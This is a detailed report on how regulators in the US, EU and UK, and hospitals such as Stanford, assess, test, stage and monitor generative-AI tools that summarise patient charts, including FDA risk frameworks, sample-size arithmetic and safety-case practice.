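Two functions that act with the same independence can differ on the consequences axis. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice also varies in risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid, and advice about chest pain or adjusting long-acting insulin high.

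The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" or "should".

Innolitics and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce say that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such output less directive. Hall Render says only that it "may not" help, and Crowell & Moring say the FDA is still considering the point. The reasoning is sound either way, because a patient who reads "double your insulin tonight, and talk to your doctor" has still been told to double her insulin. By the same logic, a banner telling physicians to verify an AI summary would not make the summary's suggestions less directive.

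Conversations are harder to place on the grid because a chat can begin with facts and end with instructions. The FDA is also considering whether a function poses more risk when its user is a patient or a generalist, who may find it harder to spot a mistake. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, it counts both overestimating and underestimating urgency as errors, since sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

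*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard that grades risk by the probability and severity of harm. As software acts more independently, fewer people oversee it, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This assumes that the people overseeing the software catch its errors. If physicians missed most wrong orders, as clinicians in the children's discharge trial missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations, the risk from supervised software would be much closer to that from autonomous software than the grid suggests.

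The FDA says on its web page that it wrote the paper for discussion only, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it proposes no policy changes. The January guidance therefore still applies. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt these ideas. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the two frameworks share some concepts but do not match exactly.

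Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid grades the risk of devices but doesn't help a developer determine whether a particular function is a device. The FDA also hasn't said how positions on the grid correspond to its three device classes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI.

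The Chamber wants clear criteria and worked examples, because without them developers and FDA reviewers could put similar products in different categories. It also worries about sharp boundaries between categories. If a slight change in wording greatly reduced a developer's obligations, the developer might reword the tool's output to fit the less demanding category without making the tool safer.

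### Six chart functions on the two axes

The table below applies the FDA's reasoning to six things a chart tool might do. The placements are interpretations, not FDA rulings, and the last column assumes a US hospital where only clinicians see the output.

| Function | Activity | Harm if the output is wrong | Likely US status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list | Non-directive | Limited to severe, depending on the drug | Not a device |
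| Problem-focused summary | Mostly non-directive | Limited to severe, depending on what it omits | Usually not a device |
| Summary that infers a care plan | Action-directing | Often serious | Depends on urgency, alternatives and whether the clinician can review the basis |
| Flag for hospice referral | Mildly action-directing | Limited for a wrong flag, greater for a missed patient | Probably not a priority for enforcement if the clinician can review the basis |
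| Answer to "what should I do next?" | Action-directing | Limited to severe, depending on the patient | A device if intended for urgent decisions |
| Order placed automatically | Action-taking | Limited for a repeat blood test, severe for some drugs | Probably a device |

Output that doesn't recommend an action can still be dangerous. For example, if the medication list gives the wrong apixaban dose, a surgeon could copy it into a prescription.

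A problem-focused summary covers one part of the patient's health. An anaesthetist who asks about the knee-replacement patient's heart should learn about her atrial fibrillation and apixaban. The tool could reasonably leave out her reaction to cefazolin, which has nothing to do with the question. The omission becomes dangerous if the anaesthetist, or a colleague who reads the answer later, mistakes it for a complete summary.

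A summary that infers a care plan can be directive without looking like advice. Suppose it ends, "Apixaban to stop two days before surgery," although nobody has made that decision. The sentence reads like a colleague's plan, so the surgical team may follow it without asking who decided. This kind of mistake is plausible, since researchers at both UCSF and Stanford found errors in care plans. If a tool regularly writes plans that aren't in the record, the FDA would have good reason to look at its actual output as well as its marketing, even if the developer says it only summarises.

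The hospice flag resembles the FDA's example of software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway. A palliative care doctor can open a flagged patient's chart and disagree, but the law's independent-review condition doesn't help patients the tool misses, because the doctor has no recommendation to review.

The answer to "what should I do next?" could fall almost anywhere on the consequences axis. Before routine knee surgery, a sensible answer might be to check the patient's kidney function, decide when to stop apixaban and ask about drug reactions. If she were suddenly breathless, the same question would be about an emergency. Stating that the tool is only for non-urgent use wouldn't stop a physician from typing the question, and users of Saint-Luc's assistant already ask it for this kind of help. Hall Render advises companies assessing whether a product is a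 device to consider its realistic outputs and interactions, as well as what they claim about it.

An automatic order is supervised if it waits for a clinician's signature, but fully autonomous if it goes straight to the pharmacy, because the clinician then has no chance to decide whether to act. If the summary omits the cefazolin letter, the anaesthetist might still ask the patient about allergies before giving the drug. If software ordered the drug from the same incomplete summary, the pharmacist or the nurse would have to ask.

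### How an accurate summary can steer a decision

Suppose the knee-replacement patient becomes breathless five days after her operation. Here are two invented summaries of the same chart:

- "Day 5 after knee replacement. Atrial fibrillation. Weight up 3 kg since surgery. Both ankles swollen."
- "Day 5 after knee replacement. Apixaban stopped for surgery and not restarted. Left calf newly painful."

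Every statement in both summaries is true. The weight gain and swollen ankles suggest heart failure, which a physician might treat with a drug that removes excess fluid. The missed apixaban and painful calf suggest a blood clot in the lung, which would call for an urgent scan and probably a blood thinner. Neither summary recommends anything, but a busy physician could make a different first decision depending on which one she read.

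Wording and order can have similar effects. A nurse could write of the same morning that a patient "refused physiotherapy", which suggests an uncooperative patient, or "was too breathless for physiotherapy", which suggests a sick one. The clinician's question matters too. If she asks the tool for evidence of heart failure, even a careful answer may look like the first summary.

Software that checks claims against the record would give both summaries a perfect score. A tool that looks for omissions might flag the missing apixaban, but only if it ranked that fact as important. The legal safeguard helps little here because it requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and neither summary contains a recommendation. The FDA's idea of directiveness as a matter of degree fits better, though someone would still have to decide how selective a summary can be before it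 counts as directive.

Human handovers steer decisions in the same way, and any summary has to leave things out, so it would be unreasonable to treat every choice of emphasis as medical advice. But a widely used tool that tends to emphasize heart failure first could influence thousands of decisions, while a physician with the same habit influences her own patients and a few colleagues. A tool could also be inconsistent, as Epic's was at Mount Sinai, so chance could determine which version of a summary a physician sees.

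Researchers could test whether the choice of facts in a summary changes clinicians' decisions by randomly giving them different accurate summaries of the same charts. If it does, a low error rate is not enough to show that the tool is only assisting them.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. UpDoc is an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. In June 2026, its maker announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics dates the clearance to 23 December 2025. But in September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI.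 A Congressional Research Service report dated 10 June, before UpDoc's announcement, also found no sign of one.

The FDA has cleared the UpDoc app. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (K253281) finds it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin management system the agency had already cleared, but never mentions generative AI or language models. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings by typing, speaking or connecting a glucose monitor, and the software calculates the dose from the clinician's settings.

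The app includes a "Conversation Service", which could well use an LLM, but the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The developer may make certain changes without a new application only if that logic stays deterministic. The FDA lists the product as a drug dose calculator in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

Both accounts could therefore be true if UpDoc uses an LLM to talk to patients and the FDA reserves "generative AI-enabled" for devices whose medical function depends on generative AI. Innolitics makes a similar distinction, describing "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". But the spokesperson's reported comment was not about UpDoc, so the FDA's reasoning remains uncertain.

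UpDoc is a weak precedent for chart summaries under either reading, because a developer can test a dose calculation against a fixed rule, while a chart summary has no single correct answer. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to several generative AI products, including a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, but this status does not authorize companies to sell them.

### How the EU and the UK draw the line

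Unlike US law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has no general exclusion for software whose advice a clinician can review independently. Its Rule 11 puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so an outside body must assess the product before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

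The EU's medical device rules would probably not cover a simple medication list, because software that only stores or retrieves records is not a medical device. A summary that infers a care plan would probably be covered, even if it linked every sentence to its source. Problem-focused summaries are harder to classify, because their developers could describe them as a faster way to read the record, but physicians use them to make treatment decisions.

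The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, but these don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU has moved the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems that are not part of such products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It delays duties under the AI Act but does not suspend the device rules, which developers must still follow before 2028.

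The UK has its own device regulations. In April 2025, NHS England said in guidance on AI scribes that software that only transcribes speech was probably not a medical device, but that software using generative AI to summarise probably was. The guidance covered consultations, but the same reasoning could apply to chart summaries, because in both cases the model selects information and generates the wording. A chart summariser that US law would usually leave unregulated could therefore be a medical device in England even if it made no recommendations.

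## What evidence a tool should produce before it is used in care

Because US device rules leave out most ordinary chart summary tools, hospitals often have to demand the evidence themselves before clinicians start using one.

Published studies rarely show how a tool performs in daily care. Of the 78 studies Ferreira and Rosa (2026) reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare*, only nine tested a model in real clinical work. Another 52 used only benchmarks or past records, and the remaining 17 simulated a clinical workflow.

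### Seven steps before release

The sequence below starts with cheap tests that cannot affect patients and moves towards live records, so a hospital can drop a poor tool early. The example tool summarises charts for anaesthetists before planned surgery. The pass marks are illustrative and do not come from an official standard.

| Step | Question | Evidence | Sample pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
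| 1. Define the use | What may staff use the tool for, and what is forbidden? | A one-page statement | The software blocks each forbidden use, or a named person is responsible for preventing it | Head of anaesthesia |
| 2. List the hazards | How could the tool hurt a patient? | A hazard log | Every potentially fatal hazard has a control that works even if the reader notices nothing | Clinical safety officer |
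| 3. Test on local records | Does the tool find what matters in this hospital's charts? | Summaries of 300 past charts, compared with expert-agreed answers | No missed life-threatening drug reactions, and no more serious errors than anaesthetists make in their usual chart review | Clinicians who did not build or choose the tool |
| 4. Vary the test | Do results hold for repeat runs, messy records and different patients? | Five summaries of each chart, with results for each patient group | All five summaries contain the essential facts for 98% of charts | The same clinicians |
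| 5. Test clinicians with the tool | How many errors do they catch? | Summaries containing 100 planted serious errors | Clinicians catch at least 88 | Patient safety team |
| 6. Run it in the background | Does it work on live records? | Four weeks of hidden output | Every data source loads for 99% of patients, and reviewers find no new kind of serious error | Clinical safety officer and head of IT |
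| 7. Decide | Does the evidence meet the criteria? | A written safety case | The tool meets every criterion, or the hospital narrows its use | A named executive, with a veto for the safety officer |

The statement of use might allow summaries of adults' charts, read by an anaesthetist at least a day before planned surgery. It might forbid using the tool in emergencies, asking it about treatment, and pasting its output into the record. A vague statement makes every later step harder because nobody can design a test for an undefined task. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) likewise warns that the agency may struggle to classify a device by risk if its intended use is not well defined.

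Chat tools are the hardest to define. Shah and colleagues found 849 clusters of medical tasks in ChatEHR's logs, and no hospital could set a passing score for each. Instead, a hospital could approve the most common tasks and have the software warn users when a question falls outside them.

A hazard log records each way the tool could hurt someone, along with the causes, the controls and the person responsible. An entry prompted by the knee-replacement patient's cefazolin letter might look like this.

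| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary leaves out a life-threatening drug reaction |
| Possible causes | The other hospital's letters did not load, or the model treated an old letter as unimportant |
| Possible harm | A severe allergic reaction under anaesthesia |
| Control that depends on the reader | The anaesthetist asks the patient about drug reactions |
| Control that does not | A keyword search of all letters, with any matches shown above the summary |
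| Evidence that the controls work | Results of steps 3, 5 and 6 |
| Owner | Head of anaesthesia |

The keyword search is crude, but it would find the letter even if the LLM ignored it, as long as the letter had loaded and contained one of the search terms.

For the local test, the hospital needs a reference set. Two clinicians should each read every chart in full and list what an anaesthetist must know, and a third should settle their disagreements. At 15 minutes a chart, the reading alone would take the two clinicians a combined 150 hours for 300 charts. Taking the answers from old summaries would be quicker, but those have omissions too.

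In a test for missed drug reactions, all 300 charts should record a reaction. The hospital shouldn't pick the charts only from its allergy lists, because the test would then leave out patients whose reactions appear only in a letter. Anaesthetists should review the same charts in the time they normally have, so that the hospital can compare the tool with existing practice.

Even a small local test can stop a weak tool from being used in care. In Stanford's 2024 pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries drafted for nurses were. Shah and colleagues report that the nursing tool needed substantial changes to its prompts and data.

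Step 4 tests whether a good result was luck. If a tool includes an essential fact 95% of the time and each run is independent, all five summaries of the same chart will include it only 77% of the time. Testers should also reorder the notes, use the longest charts, and remove a data source to see whether the tool reports the gap.

Evaluators should compare results for different groups of patients. Only 18 of the 78 studies in Ferreira and Rosa's review reported any analysis of bias. For chart tools, the groups should reflect differences in records as well as in people. Patients who speak through an interpreter may have less detailed notes, and patients who have moved often may have more of their history in outside letters. Small groups give weak evidence, since a tool that makes no errors for 30 patients could still make errors for nearly one in ten patients in the wider group.

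Step 5 measures how well clinicians catch errors when they check summaries. The hospital plants wrong doses, invented scans, misread abbreviations and omissions in summaries of past patients. Most summaries should contain no planted error, because clinicians who keep finding them will become unusually alert. If one summary in ten contains a planted error, planting 100 errors requires 1,000 summaries. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of checking, or roughly four hours each for 20 clinicians.

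If clinicians caught 88 of the 100 errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 80% and 93%. The range would be somewhat wider if some clinicians were much more careful than others. None of the catch rates measured so far, which run from 27% to 83%, would pass. A hospital whose clinicians fell short wouldn't have to reject the tool, but it could no longer count their check as a reliable control in its hazard log.

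Step 6 is a shadow deployment, in which the hospital runs the tool on live records but hides its output from those giving care. Reviewers compare a sample of the hidden summaries with the charts. This can expose faults that a tidy set of past records would not, such as letters that arrive late or pathology results that the software never indexed. The hospital also needs a rule for when a hidden summary includes a danger that the patient's team has missed. Reviewers would have to tell the team, even though this would slightly spoil the test.

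By step 7, the decision should mostly be a comparison of results with criteria fixed in advance. Without such criteria, people who have spent months on a tool will be tempted to call whatever it achieved good enough. A tool that passes on short charts but fails on long ones could start with approval for short charts only.

### How many cases are enough

The sample pass marks depend on the rule of three, which comes from a short calculation. If a tool causes serious harm at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

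(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, taking logarithms gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious harm | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 58 | About 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

None of the 58 AI-assisted records in the children's emergency department trial involved serious harm, but a hospital that discharged 50 patients a day with a tool at the 5% limit would still harm two or three of them daily.

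One bad case in *n* raises the upper limit on the true rate to about 4.7/*n*. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite heart scan reports for patients. Reviewers found one hallucination in 60 reports, which wrongly suggested that a patient needed a pacemaker. The true rate could therefore be nearly 8%, and Sun and colleagues say that the result does not establish safety in routine use. A hospital that planned to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 cases would need about 4,700 if one case went wrong.

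These numbers hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the hospital needs 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. The cases must also be representative of future patients and independent of each other, so ten summaries of the same chart don't count as ten cases.

Reading 3,000 summaries and their full charts, at 17 minutes for each pair, would take 850 hours. Showing that a tool is safer than current practice is harder still. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

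Hospitals can learn more from fewer charts by choosing them deliberately. Suppose one surgical patient in 50 has a life-threatening drug reaction on record. A random sample of 15,000 surgical charts would contain about 300 charts with such a reaction, so testing 300 of those charts alone is as informative about this hazard as testing the whole sample. If the tool misses none of the 300, it probably misses such a reaction in fewer than 1 in 5,000 surgical patients. This method works only for hazards that somebody has thought of, so the hospital also needs live records and a random sample.

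### The FDA's competency approach

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers a similar sequence for generative AI devices. It borrows from how medicine evaluates doctors, with tests of competence followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as saying that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test with the usual representative sample. The agency would test the finished product as users will see it, "not the foundation model standing alone." That is sensible for chart tools, because a strong model can still produce a poor summary if the software gives it the wrong notes.

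The tests of competence, which the FDA calls benchmarking, have ten elements. The descriptions below follow Innolitics, and the last column is an interpretation.

| Element | What testers would look for | Importance for chart summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | False reassurance, and too much or too little escalation | High for screening tools, lower for plain summaries |
| Staying within scope | Drift or manipulation that leads to forbidden tasks, and excessive refusals | High for chat windows |
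| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | High, because records often conflict |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Use of current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | Moderate |
| Gathering and analysing information | Missed possibilities and premature conclusions | High |
| Quantitative analysis | Wrong doses, unit conversions and implausible values | High |
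| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, and automation bias | Moderate, mainly for automation bias |
| Robustness | Different answers after repeat runs, rewording or reordering | High |
| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects or literacy levels | High |
| Agentic competence | Poor planning, unnoticed tool errors and irreversible actions without a human checkpoint | High only if the tool acts, for example by placing orders |

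Robustness deserves more attention than it usually gets, because Epic's tool at Mount Sinai often produced a different account of the same patient when it was rerun.

None of the ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, specifically covers leaving facts out of a summary. A developer could test for omissions as part of task fidelity. But a tool could do well on guidelines, doses and communication while regularly missing old letters, so a hospital should ask for omission results separately.

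Under the FDA's principles for the tests, developers would set their methods and pass marks in advance, and the people judging the answers would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics reports that the same independence would apply to an LLM judge. Public benchmarks are a weak substitute, because a model may have seen the questions during training, nearly every model may already score highly, and the questions may not resemble real patients.

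Good benchmark results would lead to clinical confirmation, which can take five forms. In rising order of rigour and patient exposure, they are:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which runs the tool on past patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment.
3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing its source.
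5. A prospective study, which follows patients while clinicians use the tool and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA would ask for more evidence from devices that rank higher on its two-axis framework, and some devices might never need a prospective study. Testing with actors would add little for chart summaries, but the other four forms of evidence apply. Retrospective tests can find omissions and a shadow deployment can find data faults, but only a prospective study can show whether patients do better.

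The FDA has not decided what level of performance is good enough. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two possible comparators, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice." A tool that summarizes charts could fail against the panel and pass easily against the median clinician, because a panel with unlimited time would find nearly everything in the record, while a clinician with two minutes would miss much of it.

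According to WSGR, a US law firm, the agency is also asking whether to compare a device with what would happen without it, which could be unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or no intervention. For some devices, it might test the clinician and the AI together. Both ideas suit chart tools, since a hospital needs to know whether anaesthetists miss fewer dangers with summaries than without them.

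Developers still have little guidance for planning. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, thinks the agency skipped the more basic question of how to write design requirements, which normally determine the pass marks, for software whose outputs vary and whose model keeps changing. She expects sample sizes to be the hard part of clinical confirmation.

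The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies bring AI devices to market, strongly favours this because a study before launch tests only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small developer. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. For a hospital, the trade is most defensible when early errors would waste time, as with a tool that flags too many charts, and least so when a single error could kill a patient.

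### How Stanford approved ChatEHR

Stanford began piloting the ChatEHR chat window with 15 users in January 2025 and had more than 150 by the end of June. Users completed two surveys, and the team interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff. To choose the model's standing instructions, the team tried three versions on ten patient records, asking five questions about each, and a physician scored the 150 answers.

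The pilot's July summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each, and 44% had no more than one. Stanford's executives saw the pilot results in August and approved a release across the organisation, which began on 9 September. Staff had to watch the training video first, and 99 of the 114 who gave feedback on it said it had prepared them to use the tool.

Shah and colleagues describe Stanford's formal process for approving AI, set up in 2023, which sorts tools by risk and specifies assessments for each. However, their account of the ChatEHR decision gives no numerical pass mark. Readers can't tell whether 2.49 unsupported claims per summary was comfortably below the executives' limit, or whether they had a limit at all. That rate would have allowed release under a maximum of three but not under a maximum of one.

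Several facts support the decision. The pilot used real clinicians and real records, which few published studies do, and its error rate predicted later performance fairly well (2.33 in the first three months after release). Users had been told to verify answers, and the summaries did not enter the record automatically. Stanford staff could already paste chart text into SecureGPT, so refusing ChatEHR would not have stopped them from using LLMs with patient records.

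Delay would also have meant missing some benefits. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy in which nearly 70 stains had shown only a cancer of uncertain type. ChatEHR found another hospital's diagnosis of a rare skin-type cancer in the record, and specialists then confirmed that diagnosis. A single success is little evidence of a tool's average effect, but a count of errors leaves out benefits like this one.

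The main objection to the decision is missing evidence. Shah and colleagues' account includes no count of omissions, no measure of how many errors users caught, and no comparison with clinicians' usual chart review. ChatEHR did not yet link its statements to the record, which slowed the verification that Stanford relied on. The pilot's users were also probably keener than average, since word of mouth had produced a waiting list, and the team that presented the results had built the tool.

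A few unsupported claims per summary add up quickly after a wide release. Shah and colleagues' 10% sample of sessions from September to December contained 719 summaries, so ChatEHR probably wrote about 7,200 in those 12 weeks. At 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, that would be roughly 200 a day. Many were probably harmless, but the published results do not include the share that could have hurt someone.

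Stanford released one chat window for both searching charts and summarizing them. On this evidence, it was reasonable to approve it as a search aid for users who go back to the chart. Approval is harder to defend for summaries that clinicians read instead of the chart, because nobody had measured what those readers would miss.

### Safety cases in England and guidance in the US

England requires hospitals to write down the reasoning that Stanford's published account leaves out. It has two health IT standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that NHS organisations must comply with DCB0160 and that buyers routinely check whether a manufacturer has met DCB0129.

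A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and produce a hazard log and a safety case report. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dated or numbered versions.

The hospital then does its own assessment. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160?* describes a multidisciplinary team that writes a risk management plan, keeps a hazard log and summarises the system's safety in a report for top management to approve. For the anaesthetists' tool, the team might claim in its report that summaries are acceptably safe for adults before planned surgery, and support this by listing each serious hazard, its control, and the test showing that the control works.

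Writing out the safety argument exposes its weak links. Hospitals have a right to see the manufacturer's safety case report, and the NHS advises them to look for risk controls the manufacturer has passed on to them. The developer of a summary tool might well write, "the clinician will check the output against the record." The hospital would then be responsible for making that control work. To show that it does, the hospital would need data on the share of errors clinicians catch, and protected time for them to check. Without these, the safety case would rest on an assumption that checking works.

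The standards require organisations to manage and document risk, but each hospital must set its own pass marks, so a careless one could produce a well-presented report with little evidence behind it. The standards also predate hospitals' use of LLMs. NHS England began reviewing them in December 2024, and Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists the clinical risks of AI among the reasons. A consultation on improving both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

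US hospitals have more freedom than English ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, risk assessment, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety incidents, much of which overlaps with the English standards. But the guidance was voluntary when published and did not require a safety case. A US hospital can follow it and still have no single document that explains why a particular tool is safe enough. This makes it harder for an outsider or the hospital's next safety officer to examine the decision to use the tool.

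### What small hospitals cannot do alone

Stanford's data scientists work inside its IT department, and few hospitals have a similar setup. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which speaks for small businesses within the US government, says many small hospitals lack AI governance structures and legal or technical expertise. This makes them less able to assess vendors' claims, manage risk or negotiate complex contracts.

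Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a tool quickly. A hospital with five admissions a day would need 600 days to collect 3,000 cases, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The hospital may never see enough patients from a small group to test how well the tool works for that group.

Other organisations could take on much of this work. Developers could supply their hazard logs and test results, which English hospitals can already demand. The FDA is considering a role for independent bodies, which Arnold & Porter say could maintain test data, run parts of an assessment or provide expert judges. WSGR adds that such a body could withhold its test data from developers so that they could not train on the answers. Ten small hospitals could also pool 300 cases each.

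Those arrangements will not appear automatically for chart summaries. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to apply any new evaluation standards only to medical devices, and not to decision support software that the law excludes from that category. This would spare hospitals some cost and delay, but a small hospital would then have to get its evidence from the vendor or other hospitals.

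Pooled results also can't reveal a local fault like Saint-Luc's missing pathology results, so each hospital has to do some of its own testing. It could check that every type of document reaches the model, run the tool on 30 of its own charts, and give its clinicians a few summaries with planted errors. Thirty charts are far too few to show that serious errors are rare, but the first few with pathology results should reveal the fault if the software never loads them.

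## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

A test before release covers one version of a tool, used by one group of people on the records of that time. After release, the developer updates the model, hospitals change how they write and share notes, and new users ask for things nobody tested. A hospital therefore has to keep reassessing whether the tool is safe enough.

Updating the model behind a tool can change its performance more than anything else its developers do, and the change may be for the worse. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe, on 823 cases. Across the first four versions, changes to prompts and data formats left the median score at 83% to 84%. The fifth version used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the median rose to about 95%.

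The way people use a tool can also change as more of them get access. During the pilot of Saint-Luc's assistant, senior physicians used 25.1% of their conversations to explore possible diagnoses and 15.1% to write notes. After the hospital gave access to everyone, including nurses and students, clinical decision support made up 11.0% of conversations and note writing 20.7%. The categories don't match exactly, but managers who planned their monitoring around the pilot would have paid too little attention to drafted notes.

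### Widening access in steps

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes shadow trials, pilots and staged rollouts as ways to test a product before broad release. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, want clinicians and developers to set the pass marks together for each use, because a universal cut-off would ignore differences in clinical risk.

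The table below shows how a hospital might release the anaesthetists' summary tool. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Users | Patients | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six anaesthetists, who also read the chart | Adults having planned joint surgery | 300 summaries with every data source loading and no new kind of serious error |
| 2 | 30 anaesthetists | The same | No more residual errors than in ordinary chart review, in a random sample of 200 |
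| 3 | The same | Adults having any planned surgery | Similar results for long records and for patients who need an interpreter |
| 4 | All anaesthetists | The same | Permission lapses after a year unless the tool passes again |

Each stage expands either the group of users or the group of patients, so if errors increase, the hospital has a better idea why. A new task, such as answering questions about treatment, would need its own tests and start again at stage 1.

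Early stages mainly show whether the tool works in practice. At the earlier example's rate of one patient in 50, the 300 summaries in stage 1 would include only about six patients with a life-threatening drug reaction. That is too few to replace the test on charts chosen because they include such reactions.

The expiry date in stage 4 is based on *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021), which suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that change over time and that nobody can monitor properly. An expiry date is useful even with monitoring, because the hospital then has to decide whether to keep the tool.

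ChatEHR's final release made it available to about 47 times as many people as the pilot, although the required training slowed its spread. A hospital can also enforce limits in software. Saint-Luc's assistant takes its permissions from Epic according to each user's role, and similar controls could restrict a tool to anaesthetists. Limits on which tasks people use a tool for are harder to enforce in a chat window, where they can type anything.

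### What Stanford monitors

Stanford divides its monitoring into system function, output quality and effect on care. Shah and colleagues describe different measures for the chat window and for the automated tools that perform fixed tasks.

| | Chat window | Fixed-task tools |
|---|---|---|
| System function | Response times, errors, time-outs and types of data used | Records processed, errors and whether the same data still load |
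| Output quality | Common tasks, errors that users report and unsupported claims in sampled summaries | Clinicians' agreement and results on the reference set |
| Effect on care | Clinical or operational benefit and running costs | Follow-up of flagged patients, time saved and how often staff open or copy the output |

Monitoring makes patients safer only if somebody acts on the results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Stanford's framework. For each tool, a plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and how. The results inform decisions to update, modify or retire the tool. Keyes and colleagues warn that this is difficult in organisations whose departments have conflicting priorities and define success differently.

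The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. This brings together the right knowledge, but one of the three should have the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for the others. IHI also says that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

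### Controlling model updates

Stanford retests its fixed-task tools whenever their model changes. Shah and colleagues don't describe a similar retest for the chat window, where they estimate errors from past sessions, so users could receive summaries from a worse model before anyone had measured its error rate. A hospital could reduce this risk by saving several hundred past requests, along with the patient records as they stood at the time, and running the old and new models on them before switching.

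Because Saint-Luc runs its model on its own servers, an outside company can't change it without the hospital's knowledge. The hospital records which version produced each answer. Before volunteer physicians try a new model, Griot and colleagues test it on medical exam questions and a set of in-house tasks.

Hospitals that rely on a cloud provider have less control over changes to the model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps them on one version of a model. Hospitals could ask their vendors for the same terms. In 2024 Innolitics also proposed repeating a standard test every night to detect unexpected changes to the model.

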